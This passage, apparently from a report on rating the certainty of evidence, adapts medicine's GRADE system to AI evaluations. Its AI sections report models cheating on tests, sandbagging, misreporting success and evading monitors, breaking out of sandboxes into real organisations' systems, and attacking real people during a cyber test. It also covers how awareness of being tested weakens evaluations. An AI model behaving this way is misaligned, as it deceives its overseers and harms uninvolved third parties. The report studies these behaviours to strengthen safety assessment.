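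The second reason is a dose-response gradient, in which more of the treatment produces more of the effect. Observational studies of rofecoxib, the painkiller sold as Vioxx, put the relative risk of heart attacks and similar events at 1.33 for doses below 25 milligrams a day and 2.19 for higher doses. But a gradient can mislead. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer. The cause was smoking, and heavier smokers also drank more coffee.

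Reviewers can also raise the certainty rating by one level when any remaining bias would have made the observed effect smaller. For example, a review covering 38 million patients found higher death rates in for-profit hospitals than in non-profit ones. The non-profit hospitals probably had sicker patients, which would tend to raise their death rates. Since their death rates were lower anyway, Schünemann and colleagues think the evidence could be rated as moderate certainty.

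### A worked example: stockings on long flights

Long flights can cause blood clots in the deep veins of the leg (deep vein thrombosis, or DVT). Most of these clots cause no symptoms, but a few travel to the lungs and can kill. In 2001, Scurr and colleagues published the first trial of compression stockings for airline passengers, which had 231 participants. According to *Indications for medical compression stockings in venous and lymphatic disorders*, 10 per cent of those without stockings developed symptomless clots in the calf and none of those with stockings did. A reviewer with only this trial would have started at high certainty and probably rated the evidence down for imprecision, because there were only about a dozen clots.

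More trials followed, and a Cochrane review combined nine of them. Symptomless clots were much rarer than the first trial had suggested, but stockings still cut the risk by about 90 per cent. To calculate a passenger's risk with stockings, the reviewers multiplied the risk without them by the risk ratio. At a starting risk of 10 in 1,000 and a ratio of 0.10, the risk with stockings is 1 in 1,000. The ratio's confidence interval, 0.04 to 0.26, gives a range of 0.4 to 2.6 in 1,000, or 0 to 3 after rounding.

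Schünemann and colleagues use this review to illustrate a summary-of-findings table, which in slightly shortened form looks like this:

| Outcome | Without stockings | With stockings (95% interval) | Risk ratio (95% interval) | People (trials) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptomless DVT, low-risk passengers | 10 per 1,000 | 1 per 1,000 (0 to 3) | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.26) | 2,637 (9) | High |
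| Symptomless DVT, high-risk passengers | 30 per 1,000 | 3 per 1,000 (1 to 8) | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.26) | 2,637 (9) | High |
| Clots in surface veins | 13 per 1,000 | 6 per 1,000 (2 to 15) | 0.45 (0.18 to 1.13) | 1,804 (8) | Moderate |
| Leg swelling, scored from 0 to 10 | 6 to 9 | 4.7 points lower (4.5 to 4.9) | Does not apply | 1,246 (6) | Low |
| DVT with symptoms, clots in the lungs, death | No cases | No cases | No estimate possible | 2,821 (9) | Not rated |
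| Side effects | No figure | No complaints in four trials | No estimate possible | 1,182 (4) | Not rated |

(The handbook prints 20 per 1,000 as the starting risk for high-risk passengers, with 2 per 1,000 for those in stockings. Its own footnote says 30, and the interval of 1 to 8 fits only that figure.)

The first outcome kept its high rating because the reviewers found no serious problem with the evidence. Clots in surface veins lost one level for imprecision, since the confidence interval runs from a large reduction to a small increase. Swelling lost two levels, one because nobody had validated the scale and one because the people scoring it knew who had worn stockings. Swelling has the lowest rating in the table even though its confidence interval is extremely narrow, so a reader who looked only at the interval would overestimate the certainty of that finding.

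Nobody in the trials died or had a clot in the lungs, the outcomes passengers would worry about most. Clarke, Broderick and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Compression stockings for preventing deep vein thrombosis in airline passengers* that they can't assess whether stockings prevent these events, and that trials able to do so would have to be very large. The trials do show that the events are rare, since by a common rule of thumb, zero cases among 2,821 people means the true rate is unlikely to be much above 1 in 1,000. A panel that cited the high rating for symptomless clots as evidence that stockings save lives would be using a substitute outcome, and would have to rate the evidence down for indirectness.

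A rating also depends on the exact claim. Since 2017, the Working Group has defined certainty as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues call this definition useful in *GRADE Certainty Ratings*. For low-risk passengers, the interval implies that stockings prevent between about 7 and 10 symptomless clots per 1,000 people. If a panel considers stockings worthwhile when they prevent at least 5, the whole interval is above that threshold. If it requires at least 9, the interval crosses the threshold, and the panel might rate down the evidence from the same nine trials for imprecision.

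### Do raters agree with each other?

Two people can apply these rules to the same studies and reach different ratings. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) had ten research methods students and 15 Working Group members rate the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between pairs of raters was about 0.3 by impression and about 0.7 with GRADE (0.66 for the students and 0.72 for the members).

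That is a big improvement, though everyone had completed two training exercises and some of the study's authors had helped to develop GRADE. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans, 2015) found lower agreement, at 0.56, among researchers who used a US government version of the system. *Interrater reliability of grading strength of evidence* (Berkman, Lohr and colleagues) found that agreement also varies with the complexity of the evidence. A panel dealing with complex evidence should therefore expect some disagreement, and NHMRC recommends that two people rate each outcome independently and then discuss their differences.

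### Do high ratings hold up?

Raters can all agree and still be wrong. A harder test is whether findings with high ratings change less when new studies arrive. Gartlehner and colleagues ran this test on 50 bodies of evidence that had eventually become strong. They cut them off at earlier dates, graded the resulting 160 snapshots, and checked whether later studies had changed the estimate much.

The grades were poor predictors of which estimates would stay stable. In an earlier survey, 208 producers and users of reviews had expected at least 86 per cent of high-rated estimates to stay stable, but only 71 to 76 per cent did, depending on the definition of stable. They had expected no more than a third of the estimates in the lowest grade to stay stable, but 54 per cent did even under the strictest definition. If you took one estimate that had stayed stable and one that had not, you could use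 the grades to tell which was which about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

The study is limited because only 17 snapshots had a high rating. Evidence that eventually became strong may also have been unusually reliable from the start, which would help explain why the low-graded evidence held up so well.

A later study, *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (2024), compared 150 original Cochrane reviews with their actual updates. The table shows how often the main result kept both its direction and its statistical significance (or lack of it).

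| Original rating | Reviews | Result unchanged after the update |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 76% |
| Low | 48 | 65% |
| Very low | 28 | 75% |

High-certainty findings held up better here, but the other three levels were hard to tell apart, and very-low-certainty findings held up as well as moderate-certainty ones. Some of the top level's advantage may come from the amount of evidence, because a high rating usually requires a lot of data, and new trials can't easily change a result based on many earlier ones.

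An earlier study by Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues, *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low-quality evidence*, also found that the size of treatment effects did not differ systematically between high- and low-quality evidence. A low rating is therefore no reason to assume that a benefit is exaggerated.

All of these studies measure whether estimates are stable, and a stable estimate can still be wrong. If every trial of a treatment has the same flaw, the next trial will probably produce the same wrong answer, and the estimate will look stable. A panel can reasonably treat a "high" rating as a forecast that the estimate will stay stable. The difference between "moderate" and "low" is more useful as a record of how many problems the reviewers found.

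### Common mistakes, and two attempts to simplify

Some organisations say they used GRADE when they used only parts of it. A 2020 study by Dixon and colleagues found that US guideline developers inconsistently applied the criteria for using GRADE properly. The GRADE Working Group has published minimum requirements, including explicit consideration of every domain, and discourages "modified GRADE" systems.

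Reviewers make other mistakes within the ratings. They often judge inconsistency by I², a statistic that estimates how much of the variation between studies is due to real differences instead of chance. But I² can be very high when several large trials all show a clear benefit and differ only slightly in its size, which is no reason to doubt the benefit. Reviewers also forget to check whether the trials had enough participants in total.

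A third mistake is to treat each domain as a yes-or-no matter. Suppose the evidence on one drug has problems with bias, indirectness and imprecision that each fall just short of serious, while the evidence on another has the same three problems, each just serious enough to count. A reviewer making yes-or-no judgments would rate the first drug's evidence high and the second's very low, though the two bodies of evidence are almost equally good. Reviewers can avoid this by judging how serious each problem is, noting the close calls, and considering them together before choosing a level.

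Over 20 years, the Working Group's members published a great many papers on GRADE. Guyatt (2025), in *Why Core GRADE is needed*, introduces a simpler version, partly to deal with guidance that was out of date and poorly organised. Core GRADE is a series of seven articles in the BMJ, limited to comparisons of one treatment with one alternative. It keeps the starting levels and the five reasons to rate down, but only two of the three reasons to rate up, dropping the one about opposing bias.

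Its handling of risk of bias is an example of this simplification. Reviewers first sort the studies into low and high risk. If the high-risk studies carry most of the weight in the combined result (Guyatt and colleagues suggest a cut-off of 55 or 65 per cent), reviewers will usually rate down the certainty of the evidence. If the low-risk studies carry substantial weight, reviewers compare the results of the two groups. In a review of steroids for pneumonia, patients given steroids left hospital one day earlier in the low-risk trials and more than four days earlier in the high-risk trials. The reviewers therefore used only the low-risk trials and did not rate down. When the two groups agree, reviewers can use all the studies without rating down, because the flaws don't seem to have distorted the results.

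Core GRADE is independent of the Working Group, which has not formally endorsed it. The Working Group has a new reference, the GRADE Book, which Cochrane (2025) describes as the official source, with major changes based on decision thresholds. Newcomers now have two current guides to choose from. This is better than dozens of old papers, but not ideal, because GRADE began as an effort to reduce confusion.

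The Working Group also plans to automate ratings. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes GRADErater, a tool that applies decision rules for each domain, with a human overseeing the result. A first version is online, and its developers are evaluating it before they seek the Working Group's formal approval. They intend to add generative AI features later. The tool should make ratings more consistent, since the same inputs will lead to the same suggestion. But if users accept its suggestions in close cases without looking further, it could encourage the box-ticking that Core GRADE is meant to prevent.

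### Objections to GRADE

One objection is that the starting levels undervalue evidence that doesn't come from randomised trials. NHMRC accepts that randomised trials are not always the best basis for public health decisions. It notes that the US Community Preventive Services Task Force counts several other designs as strong evidence, including some studies that measure an outcome before and after a policy change and compare the results with those from places that made no change.

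Defenders of GRADE can point to its rules for rating up, and to ROBINS-I, a newer tool for assessing bias that lets observational studies start at high. But using ROBINS-I usually leads to the same final rating. Schünemann and colleagues say that reviewers who use it should generally still take off two levels for the lack of randomisation, and that there are very few examples where they should not.

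GRADE also has no domain for mechanism, or knowledge of how a treatment works, though raters can use such knowledge in extreme cases. A study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy found 0.85 bowel perforations per 1,000. It had no comparison group, yet Guyatt and colleagues consider it high-certainty evidence of harm, because bowels almost never perforate by themselves in a given month. Adrenaline for severe allergic shock didn't need a trial either, since patients recover quickly with it and usually did very badly without it. In less dramatic cases, a treatment with a well-understood mechanism and a moderate benefit in observational studies stays at low certainty. This may underrate some good treatments, but the coffee studies show why GRADE's developers were cautious.

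Another objection is that the weights lack a theoretical basis. It is hard to say why a serious problem with imprecision should lower a rating by exactly as much as a serious problem with bias, or why levels should be added together at all. The cut-offs for large effects have some support from modelling, which suggests that hidden differences between groups are unlikely to double a risk and very unlikely to multiply it by five. Other thresholds are conventions. Guyatt and colleagues describe three reviews that called a study high-risk after one, two and three flaws respectively. They think a threshold of one or two is reasonable and a higher one is questionable, but on how often such flaws distort a result they write: "We do not know the answer and are unlikely ever to know."

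In the 2024 study of updated reviews, results were unchanged in 93 per cent of reviews with no limitations, 75 per cent with one, 68 per cent with two and 62 per cent with three. This gives rough support for counting limitations, though it doesn't show that each one deserves the same weight.

The last objection is that a label such as "moderate" makes a series of judgements look like a measurement. *Reorientation of the GRADE System*, a letter to the BMJ in response to Core GRADE, argues that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed trials instead of examining them rigorously. It gives the example of breast screening, arguing that the trials lack proper control groups and that the US task force should have called the evidence insufficient. The letter acknowledges that GRADE is not formally applied to breast screening, so the example reveals little about GRADE itself. The general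 concern is still fair, because a busy doctor may read only the label.

Schünemann and colleagues acknowledge that GRADE involves judgement, but they say the judgements take place "within a transparent structure", and they require reviewers to explain each one. Someone who disagrees with the low rating for leg swelling can see that it depends on an unvalidated scale and a lack of blinding, and can dispute either. Reviewers who skipped the labels would still have to decide how much to trust the evidence, and Mustafa and colleagues' raters agreed far less when they did this by impression. Readers can assess the judgements only if they see the explanations, so panels that copy a rating into a guideline should copy the reasons too. The AI documents described earlier could do the same if they adopted a similar scale.

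## Grading the results of AI evaluations

AI has no widely used equivalent of GRADE. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) notes that people who check AI systems have a growing variety of methods but no framework for classifying how strong the resulting evidence is. The closest adaptation of GRADE is in *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a systematic review of ways to save computing power by sending each query only to the models it needs. The reviewers applied all five GRADE domains to benchmark studies. They set the starting certainty at high for descriptive findings, such as a classification of the methods in 2,289 studies, and at low for claims that one approach outperforms another, partly because researchers had chosen their own baselines. Every claim of the second kind ended at low or very low certainty. The review is about efficiency, not danger, but a panel on AI risk could also let the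 starting level depend on the claim.

Other groups have built scales that rank AI evidence by type. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) matches each type to the strongest claim it can support. A few chosen examples show only that something is feasible in those examples, while a controlled benchmark supports comparisons under that benchmark's conditions. *AgentStripes* (2026) rates the features of AI agents from 0 to 3 and separately grades the evidence for each rating. A strong safeguard that is described only in the documentation gets a 3 for the feature and a low grade for the evidence. These scales are useful, but like medicine's old evidence rankings, they can rank a test highly for its type even if it was badly run.

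The scheme described here adapts GRADE to evaluation results. Nobody has tested whether raters using it would agree, or whether its ratings would predict which findings later research would support. Researchers have studied both questions for GRADE, with mixed results.

### Starting levels

GRADE sets the starting level of certainty by study design. For AI evaluations, looking at the claim first makes more sense, because the same test can be excellent evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another.

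| Type of claim | Example | Starting level |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do something | It can exploit a known software flaw | High, after one success that someone has checked |
| The model cannot do something | It cannot exploit that flaw | Low |
| The model does something at a certain rate | It cheats on 5 per cent of tasks | High |
| The model changes what people can do | It helps beginners to do laboratory work | High from a randomised trial, otherwise low |

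The first two rows differ because success on a test is stronger evidence of ability than failure is of inability. A model that solves a problem once, without a leaked answer or human help, is able to solve it. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have used poor prompts, withheld a tool or stopped too early. The model could also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging, but this is also a negative result and depends on what the monitoring could detect.

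Medicine has no close match for this. A trial can test too low a dose, but nobody has to coax a drug into working.

In June, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 38 very hard software tasks to get a quick upper limit on its abilities. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before. METR concluded that it would need harder tasks to set an upper limit. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement partly on trends from earlier models and on information from Anthropic. A panel could accept the judgement but should record that it goes well beyond the test scores.

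Evaluators can restore a level to the grade of a "cannot" claim by showing that their elicitation was strong. They might let specialists work on the prompts and tools for weeks, or train the model further on similar tasks. They could also run the same procedure on another model known to have the ability. If the procedure fails to bring out the ability in that model, its failure with the model being evaluated is very weak evidence that the ability is absent.

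Claims about rates start with a high grade because counting how often something happens doesn't require a comparison group. Most problems with these claims arise when someone applies the rate outside the test.

### Reasons to rate down

**Risk of bias.** Test questions are contaminated if the model saw them, with their answers, during training. Contamination inflates scores, so it weakens a claim that a model can do something. It doesn't weaken a claim that the model can't, because the model failed even with this advantage. Weak elicitation lowers scores, so it weakens claims that a model can't do something, but not claims that it can. Reviewers should therefore ask whether a flaw could have produced the result before they lower its grade by a level.

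An automated grader's errors can make a model look more or less capable than it is. Suppose a model really succeeds at 5 per cent of tasks, and the grader recognises every success but also passes 10 per cent of the failures. The model will seem to succeed at 14.5 per cent. McCaslin and colleagues ask evaluators who use human graders to report how well the graders agree, and to flag disagreements that matter for the risk assessment. Automated graders need at least that much checking. A panel could lower a result's rating by one level if nobody has validated the grader, and by two if a known fault could account for most of the result.

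Models also cheat on evaluations, and AISI built a monitor to detect this in its own tests. It treats the measured rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some attempts. In one cyber test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. Such cheating makes a score useless as a measure of the intended skill, though it may be good evidence of a different, more worrying skill.

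**Indirectness.** A benchmark usually stands in for a harm that nobody can ethically test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies a rule from drug research that a proxy supports claims about an outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the people concerned. Doctors can use cholesterol as a proxy for heart attacks because trials have followed patients long enough to see both. Few people have tried to cause mass harm with an AI model, so nobody can check whether a benchmark score predicts success. Graders should lower the rating of benchmark evidence about such harm by at least one level, and usually two.

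The system under test can also differ from the one the decision is about. Evaluators may leave out tools that real users have, or test a version that the developer later changes. METR (2026) published its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, based on observations from September and an early snapshot of the model. Tests of the finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research gives the example of an incident much earlier in development, in which OpenAI's models got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

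Records of real use provide more direct evidence. Selena Zhang of the evaluator Transluce and colleagues studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026). An agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2 per cent of sessions, and evaded monitoring in about 2 per cent. A panel can apply these figures to ordinary coding work without lowering the evidence's grade by a level for artificial conditions. The figures are much weaker evidence of how an agent would behave given the chance to do something catastrophic.

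Studies of whether AI helps people with biological or chemical weapons look very inconsistent. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares them. Two 2024 trials, one with 15 red teams and one by Anthropic with 30 experts, found no significant help. A later trial measured an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Sonnet 4. The studies used different models, participants and tasks, so a panel should split the question into narrower ones and lower the evidence's rating for inconsistency only when tests of the same model on the same task differ without explanation.

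Often only one organisation has run a test, as Reuel and colleagues found for nearly every pairing of model and benchmark. The panel can't judge consistency from a single result, so it should record that nobody has repeated the test.

Unpublished results matter far more for reassuring claims than for alarming ones. If a model has been shown to break into a server, fifty unpublished failures don't change the fact that it can, but if a company publishes three tests that found no danger, one unpublished test that did find danger could overturn the conclusion. Reviewers should also note who controlled the text. METR drafted its summary on Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR then approved the final version. METR disclosed this, so a panel can take it into account, but a panel would prefer a summary that the developer could not edit.

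### How much 300 clean trials prove

The fifth GRADE domain, imprecision, matters most when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each trial, and evaluators run *n* independent trials without seeing any misbehaviour. The chance of that many clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

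(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. At that rate, the model would misbehave about 10,000 times in a million similar tasks. Evaluators would need about 300,000 clean trials to rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* notes that drug regulators initially treated a lack of observed harm in small trials as evidence of safety. They began to require larger, preregistered trials after failures such as thalidomide.

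The 3/*n* rule assumes that trials are independent, but evaluators often write a few dozen scenarios and run each one several times. A model that behaves well in one run of a scenario will probably behave well in the next, because the situation is almost the same, so each repeat provides less new information. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario.

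| How evaluators produced 300 clean trials | Equivalent independent trials | Approximate upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 unrelated scenarios, one run each | 300 | 1% |
| 30 scenarios, ten runs each, correlation 0.5 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 30 scenarios, ten runs each, repeats always agree | 30 | 10% |

If no trial fails, evaluators can't estimate from the results how strongly the runs are correlated, so they have to assume a figure or use one from a test in which some trials failed.

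A single flaw can affect any number of trials, even if their scenarios are otherwise unrelated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during tests. The same outside partner had built all the evaluations involved. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Similarly, if 300 scenarios share a feature that makes them look artificial, a model might behave well in all of them because of that feature.

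Evaluators can also miss failures that did occur. Anthropic first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. If a monitor catches only 80 per cent of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after 300 apparently clean trials rises from 1 to 1.25 per cent.

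When a trial has only a few successes, an average can depend on very few people. In Reflection's trial of 20 people, those using Kimi K3 scored 6.6 on average and those using Beam scored 0.4, but eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. Because the whole gap came from three participants, a panel should take off two levels for imprecision.

### When the model notices the test

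Drug researchers try to keep patients from finding out whether they got the real drug, because those who know they did may report feeling better. Evaluators can't easily hide a test from a model, because the model reads everything in it and can look for signs that the situation is artificial. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second International AI Safety Report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

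Mythos 5.2 shows how hard it is to grade evaluation results. Anthropic tested it in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that the model is supposed to stay inside. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, against 39 per cent for Mythos 5. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

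The 96 per cent figure comes from a different test and an earlier version of the model. A model can also consider that it might be in a test without being sure of it or acting on it. The figure therefore does not measure how often the model behaved well because it thought it was being tested. But it does rule out the most obvious check, comparing runs in which the model suspected a test with runs in which it did not, because there are hardly any of the latter.

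Anthropic has a measure closer to what a panel needs. It used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test influenced a substantive choice. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts met this standard, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, but complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The criticism is fair because a panel can't correct for an effect of unknown size.

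*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) makes a rough attempt to measure the effect in Fable 5.2, a closely related model. peralice used a scenario that tempts models to cheat and added one line stating that the scenario was part of a benchmark. Cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent in Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 per cent in the older Fable 5.1. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

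To explain the whole drop from 39 to 3.1 per cent, awareness of being tested would have to cut sandbox breaches to about a thirteenth of the rate without it. peralice's extra line cut cheating to about a fifth. If awareness cut breaches by the same proportion, Mythos 5.2's rate without it would be about 15 per cent, still well below 39. This estimate is crude, and Fable 5.2 may have had some awareness of being tested even without the extra line, in which case the true effect is larger.

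How many levels to take off depends on what the panel wants to claim:

| Claim about Mythos 5.2 | Levels off for awareness | Levels off for the artificial sandbox | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| It breached this sandbox less often than Mythos 5 did | 0 | 0 | High |
| It will breach sandboxes less often than Mythos 5 in real use | 1 | 1 | Low |
| It will breach them in about 3 per cent of similar situations in real use | 2 | 1 | Very low |

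The first claim is only about the test, so the models' awareness of being evaluated doesn't weaken it, and a gap of 36 percentage points is unlikely to be chance unless Anthropic ran very few scenarios. The second claim loses only one level for awareness because awareness would need a very large effect to explain the whole improvement. Some panels might want to take off two levels, since XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they know they are being evaluated. The third claim uses the 3.1 per cent figure itself, which could be several times too low.

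A model's awareness that it is being tested should lower certainty mainly when the results are reassuring. In July 2026, during an AISI cyber test, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model might behave worse when it believes a situation is simulated than when it believes the situation is real, but a panel that dismissed every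 such case would also dismiss those in which the model's belief was wrong.

The problem is likely to grow. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) finds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. Evaluators could help panels by running each scenario with and without cues that it is a test and publishing the difference in results.

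### Can a model break into real systems?

The first claim to grade in full is that a leading AI model, working as an agent with its cyber safeguards off, can gain unauthorised access to a real organisation's computer systems.

The main evidence is four incidents in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* also describes the Hugging Face case, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's production infrastructure.

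| Domain | Judgement | Levels off |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The systems were real, so the models could not have memorised a test answer. The companies had reasons to keep quiet and reported the incidents anyway | 0 |
| Indirectness | The claim is about real systems, and the models got into real systems | 0 |
| Imprecision | One success would be enough | 0 |
| Inconsistency | Two companies report the same ability, and failed attempts elsewhere do not contradict it | 0 |
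| Unpublished results | Hidden failures could not undo these successes | 0 |
| Evaluation awareness | Believing in a simulation may have made the models more willing, but not more able | 0 |
| **Certainty** | | **High** |

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, which would be a serious weakness if the claim were reassuring. It is less of a problem here because a company gains little by inventing a break-in by its own product. Anthropic also notified the affected organisations and prepared transcripts to share with METR.

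The rating applies only to the claim as worded. If the panel changed "a real organisation" to "a well-defended bank", it would have to rate down for indirectness, probably by two levels, since success against one target shows little about a much harder one. A claim about how often models do this would also need different evidence. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs of AISI's test. That is 21 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 11 to 35. All 43 runs used the same challenge with internet access deliberately switched on, so the interval can't be used to estimate how often Mythos 5 would do such things in other work.

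### Do models leave novices no more dangerous?

The second claim is that leading AI models don't meaningfully help novices cause biological harm. Hong and colleagues, who ran the 153-person laboratory trial, note that experts have not agreed on what counts as meaningful help. Suppose the panel sets the threshold at doubling a novice's chance of success.

In the trial, four of 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five of 76 people without them. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The evidence starts with a grade of "high" because the trial was randomised.

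| Domain | Judgement | Levels off |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | An independent statistician assigned the groups, and the staff who judged the results did not know who was in which | 0 |
| Imprecision | Only nine people finished, and the interval includes both a large reduction and more than a doubling | 2 |
| Indirectness | The models date from mid-2025, many participants used them poorly, and the tasks simplified the real work | 1 |
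| Inconsistency | A computer-based study found a large effect, but measured a different outcome | 0 |
| Unpublished results | Companies hold results of their own, but there is no clear sign that they have hidden any | 0 |
| Evaluation awareness | The main measure was what people did in a laboratory, and there is no sign that the models held back | 0 |
| **Certainty** | | **Very low** |

The trial was carefully run. Four people in the internet group admitted to using some AI, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the work and had a representative on the advisory board, but funders had no authority over the design. Neither problem is serious enough to lower the grade by a level.

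Imprecision is a much bigger problem. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. The tasks were far harder than they expected, so the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Because the trial would probably miss an effect of that size, it can't be good evidence that the effect is absent.

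Some of its other results also suggest that the models helped a little. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they finished one basic task about six days sooner. But people who used the models more did no better at that task than people who used them less, so there was no dose-response gradient. Participants chose how much to use the models, though, and those who were struggling may have used them more.

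The rating for indirectness depends on whether the trial's result carries over to newer models and more skilful users. Forty per cent of the people with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse, although much laboratory work depends on what you can see. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the chat logs and notebooks with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND. Of the 60 people who reached a certain planning step, the original analysis had counted 56 as getting it right. The notebooks showed that only 29 had a workable plan by their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. Bad advice from the models therefore partly explains why so few people finished. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the most important mistakes, so the same trial might give a different result today.

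The case for rating down for inconsistency is less clear. The computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues found that AI helped much more, but it had only 57 participants, of whom 10 did the written tasks and 47 with a scientific or technical background did the coding tasks. Because its outcome was so different, the panel should grade digital and physical work as separate claims. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds another possible split, between complete novices and people with some university training in biology, who may benefit more because they can ask more precise questions.

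If the claim covered only mid-2025 models and these laboratory tasks, the panel would not need to rate down for indirectness, and certainty would be low instead of very low. Neither rating means that models probably help novices. Based on this trial, the panel would also give a very low rating to the opposite claim, that current models at least double a novice's chance of success in the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Adding safeguards was reasonable given how uncertain the evidence is.

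### What the scheme cannot do

A panel that grades each claim separately still has to work out how the claims fit together. The part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment in high-stakes settings rests on eight main claims, many of them stated as likelihoods. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Another is that if such misalignment did exist, people would be somewhat likely to prevent the worst of it. The second claim is a backup for the first, so low certainty about either one weakens the case less than it would if the case depended on both. GRADE was built for questions about one treatment and one outcome at a time, and it has no rules for combining claims like these.

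*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers a partial alternative. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and it can draw on seven types of evidence, including mathematical methods, knowledge of how a system works and expert judgement. The adapted scheme handles test results well but not most of the other types. For example, it would undervalue a sound proof that a model can't reach a certain network, because a proof has no sample size.

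The most serious limit of these grades is that they can't help a panel distinguish serious threats from far-fetched ones when neither has a precedent. If nobody has ever seen an AI system sabotage the training of its successor, for example, a panel has no cases to count and no way to check whether any test predicts the outcome. All the evidence is indirect, so the claims that this will happen and that it won't would both rate very low. The same would be true of a far-fetched threat. One of the eight claims in Anthropic's report is that its threat modelling is sufficient, but no benchmark can test whether the company has thought of the important ways in which things could go wrong.

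Ratings can also change abruptly. The claim that a model under test would break into another company's systems rates high in 2026, but a panel in 2024 would have had almost no direct evidence and would probably have rated it very low.

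## Taking votes and measuring agreement

Once a panel has graded the evidence, its organisers need a way to find out what the members think. Members may vote differently in a secret ballot than by a show of hands, and the same votes can count as consensus in one study and fall well short of it in another.

### Four procedures

The most familiar procedure is to talk until everyone accepts a text, as NIH's panels did. In principle this protects minority views, because any member can block a sentence, and it forces people to answer each other's arguments. But the last person objecting comes under heavy pressure to give in, and the finished text doesn't show how close the panel came to splitting.

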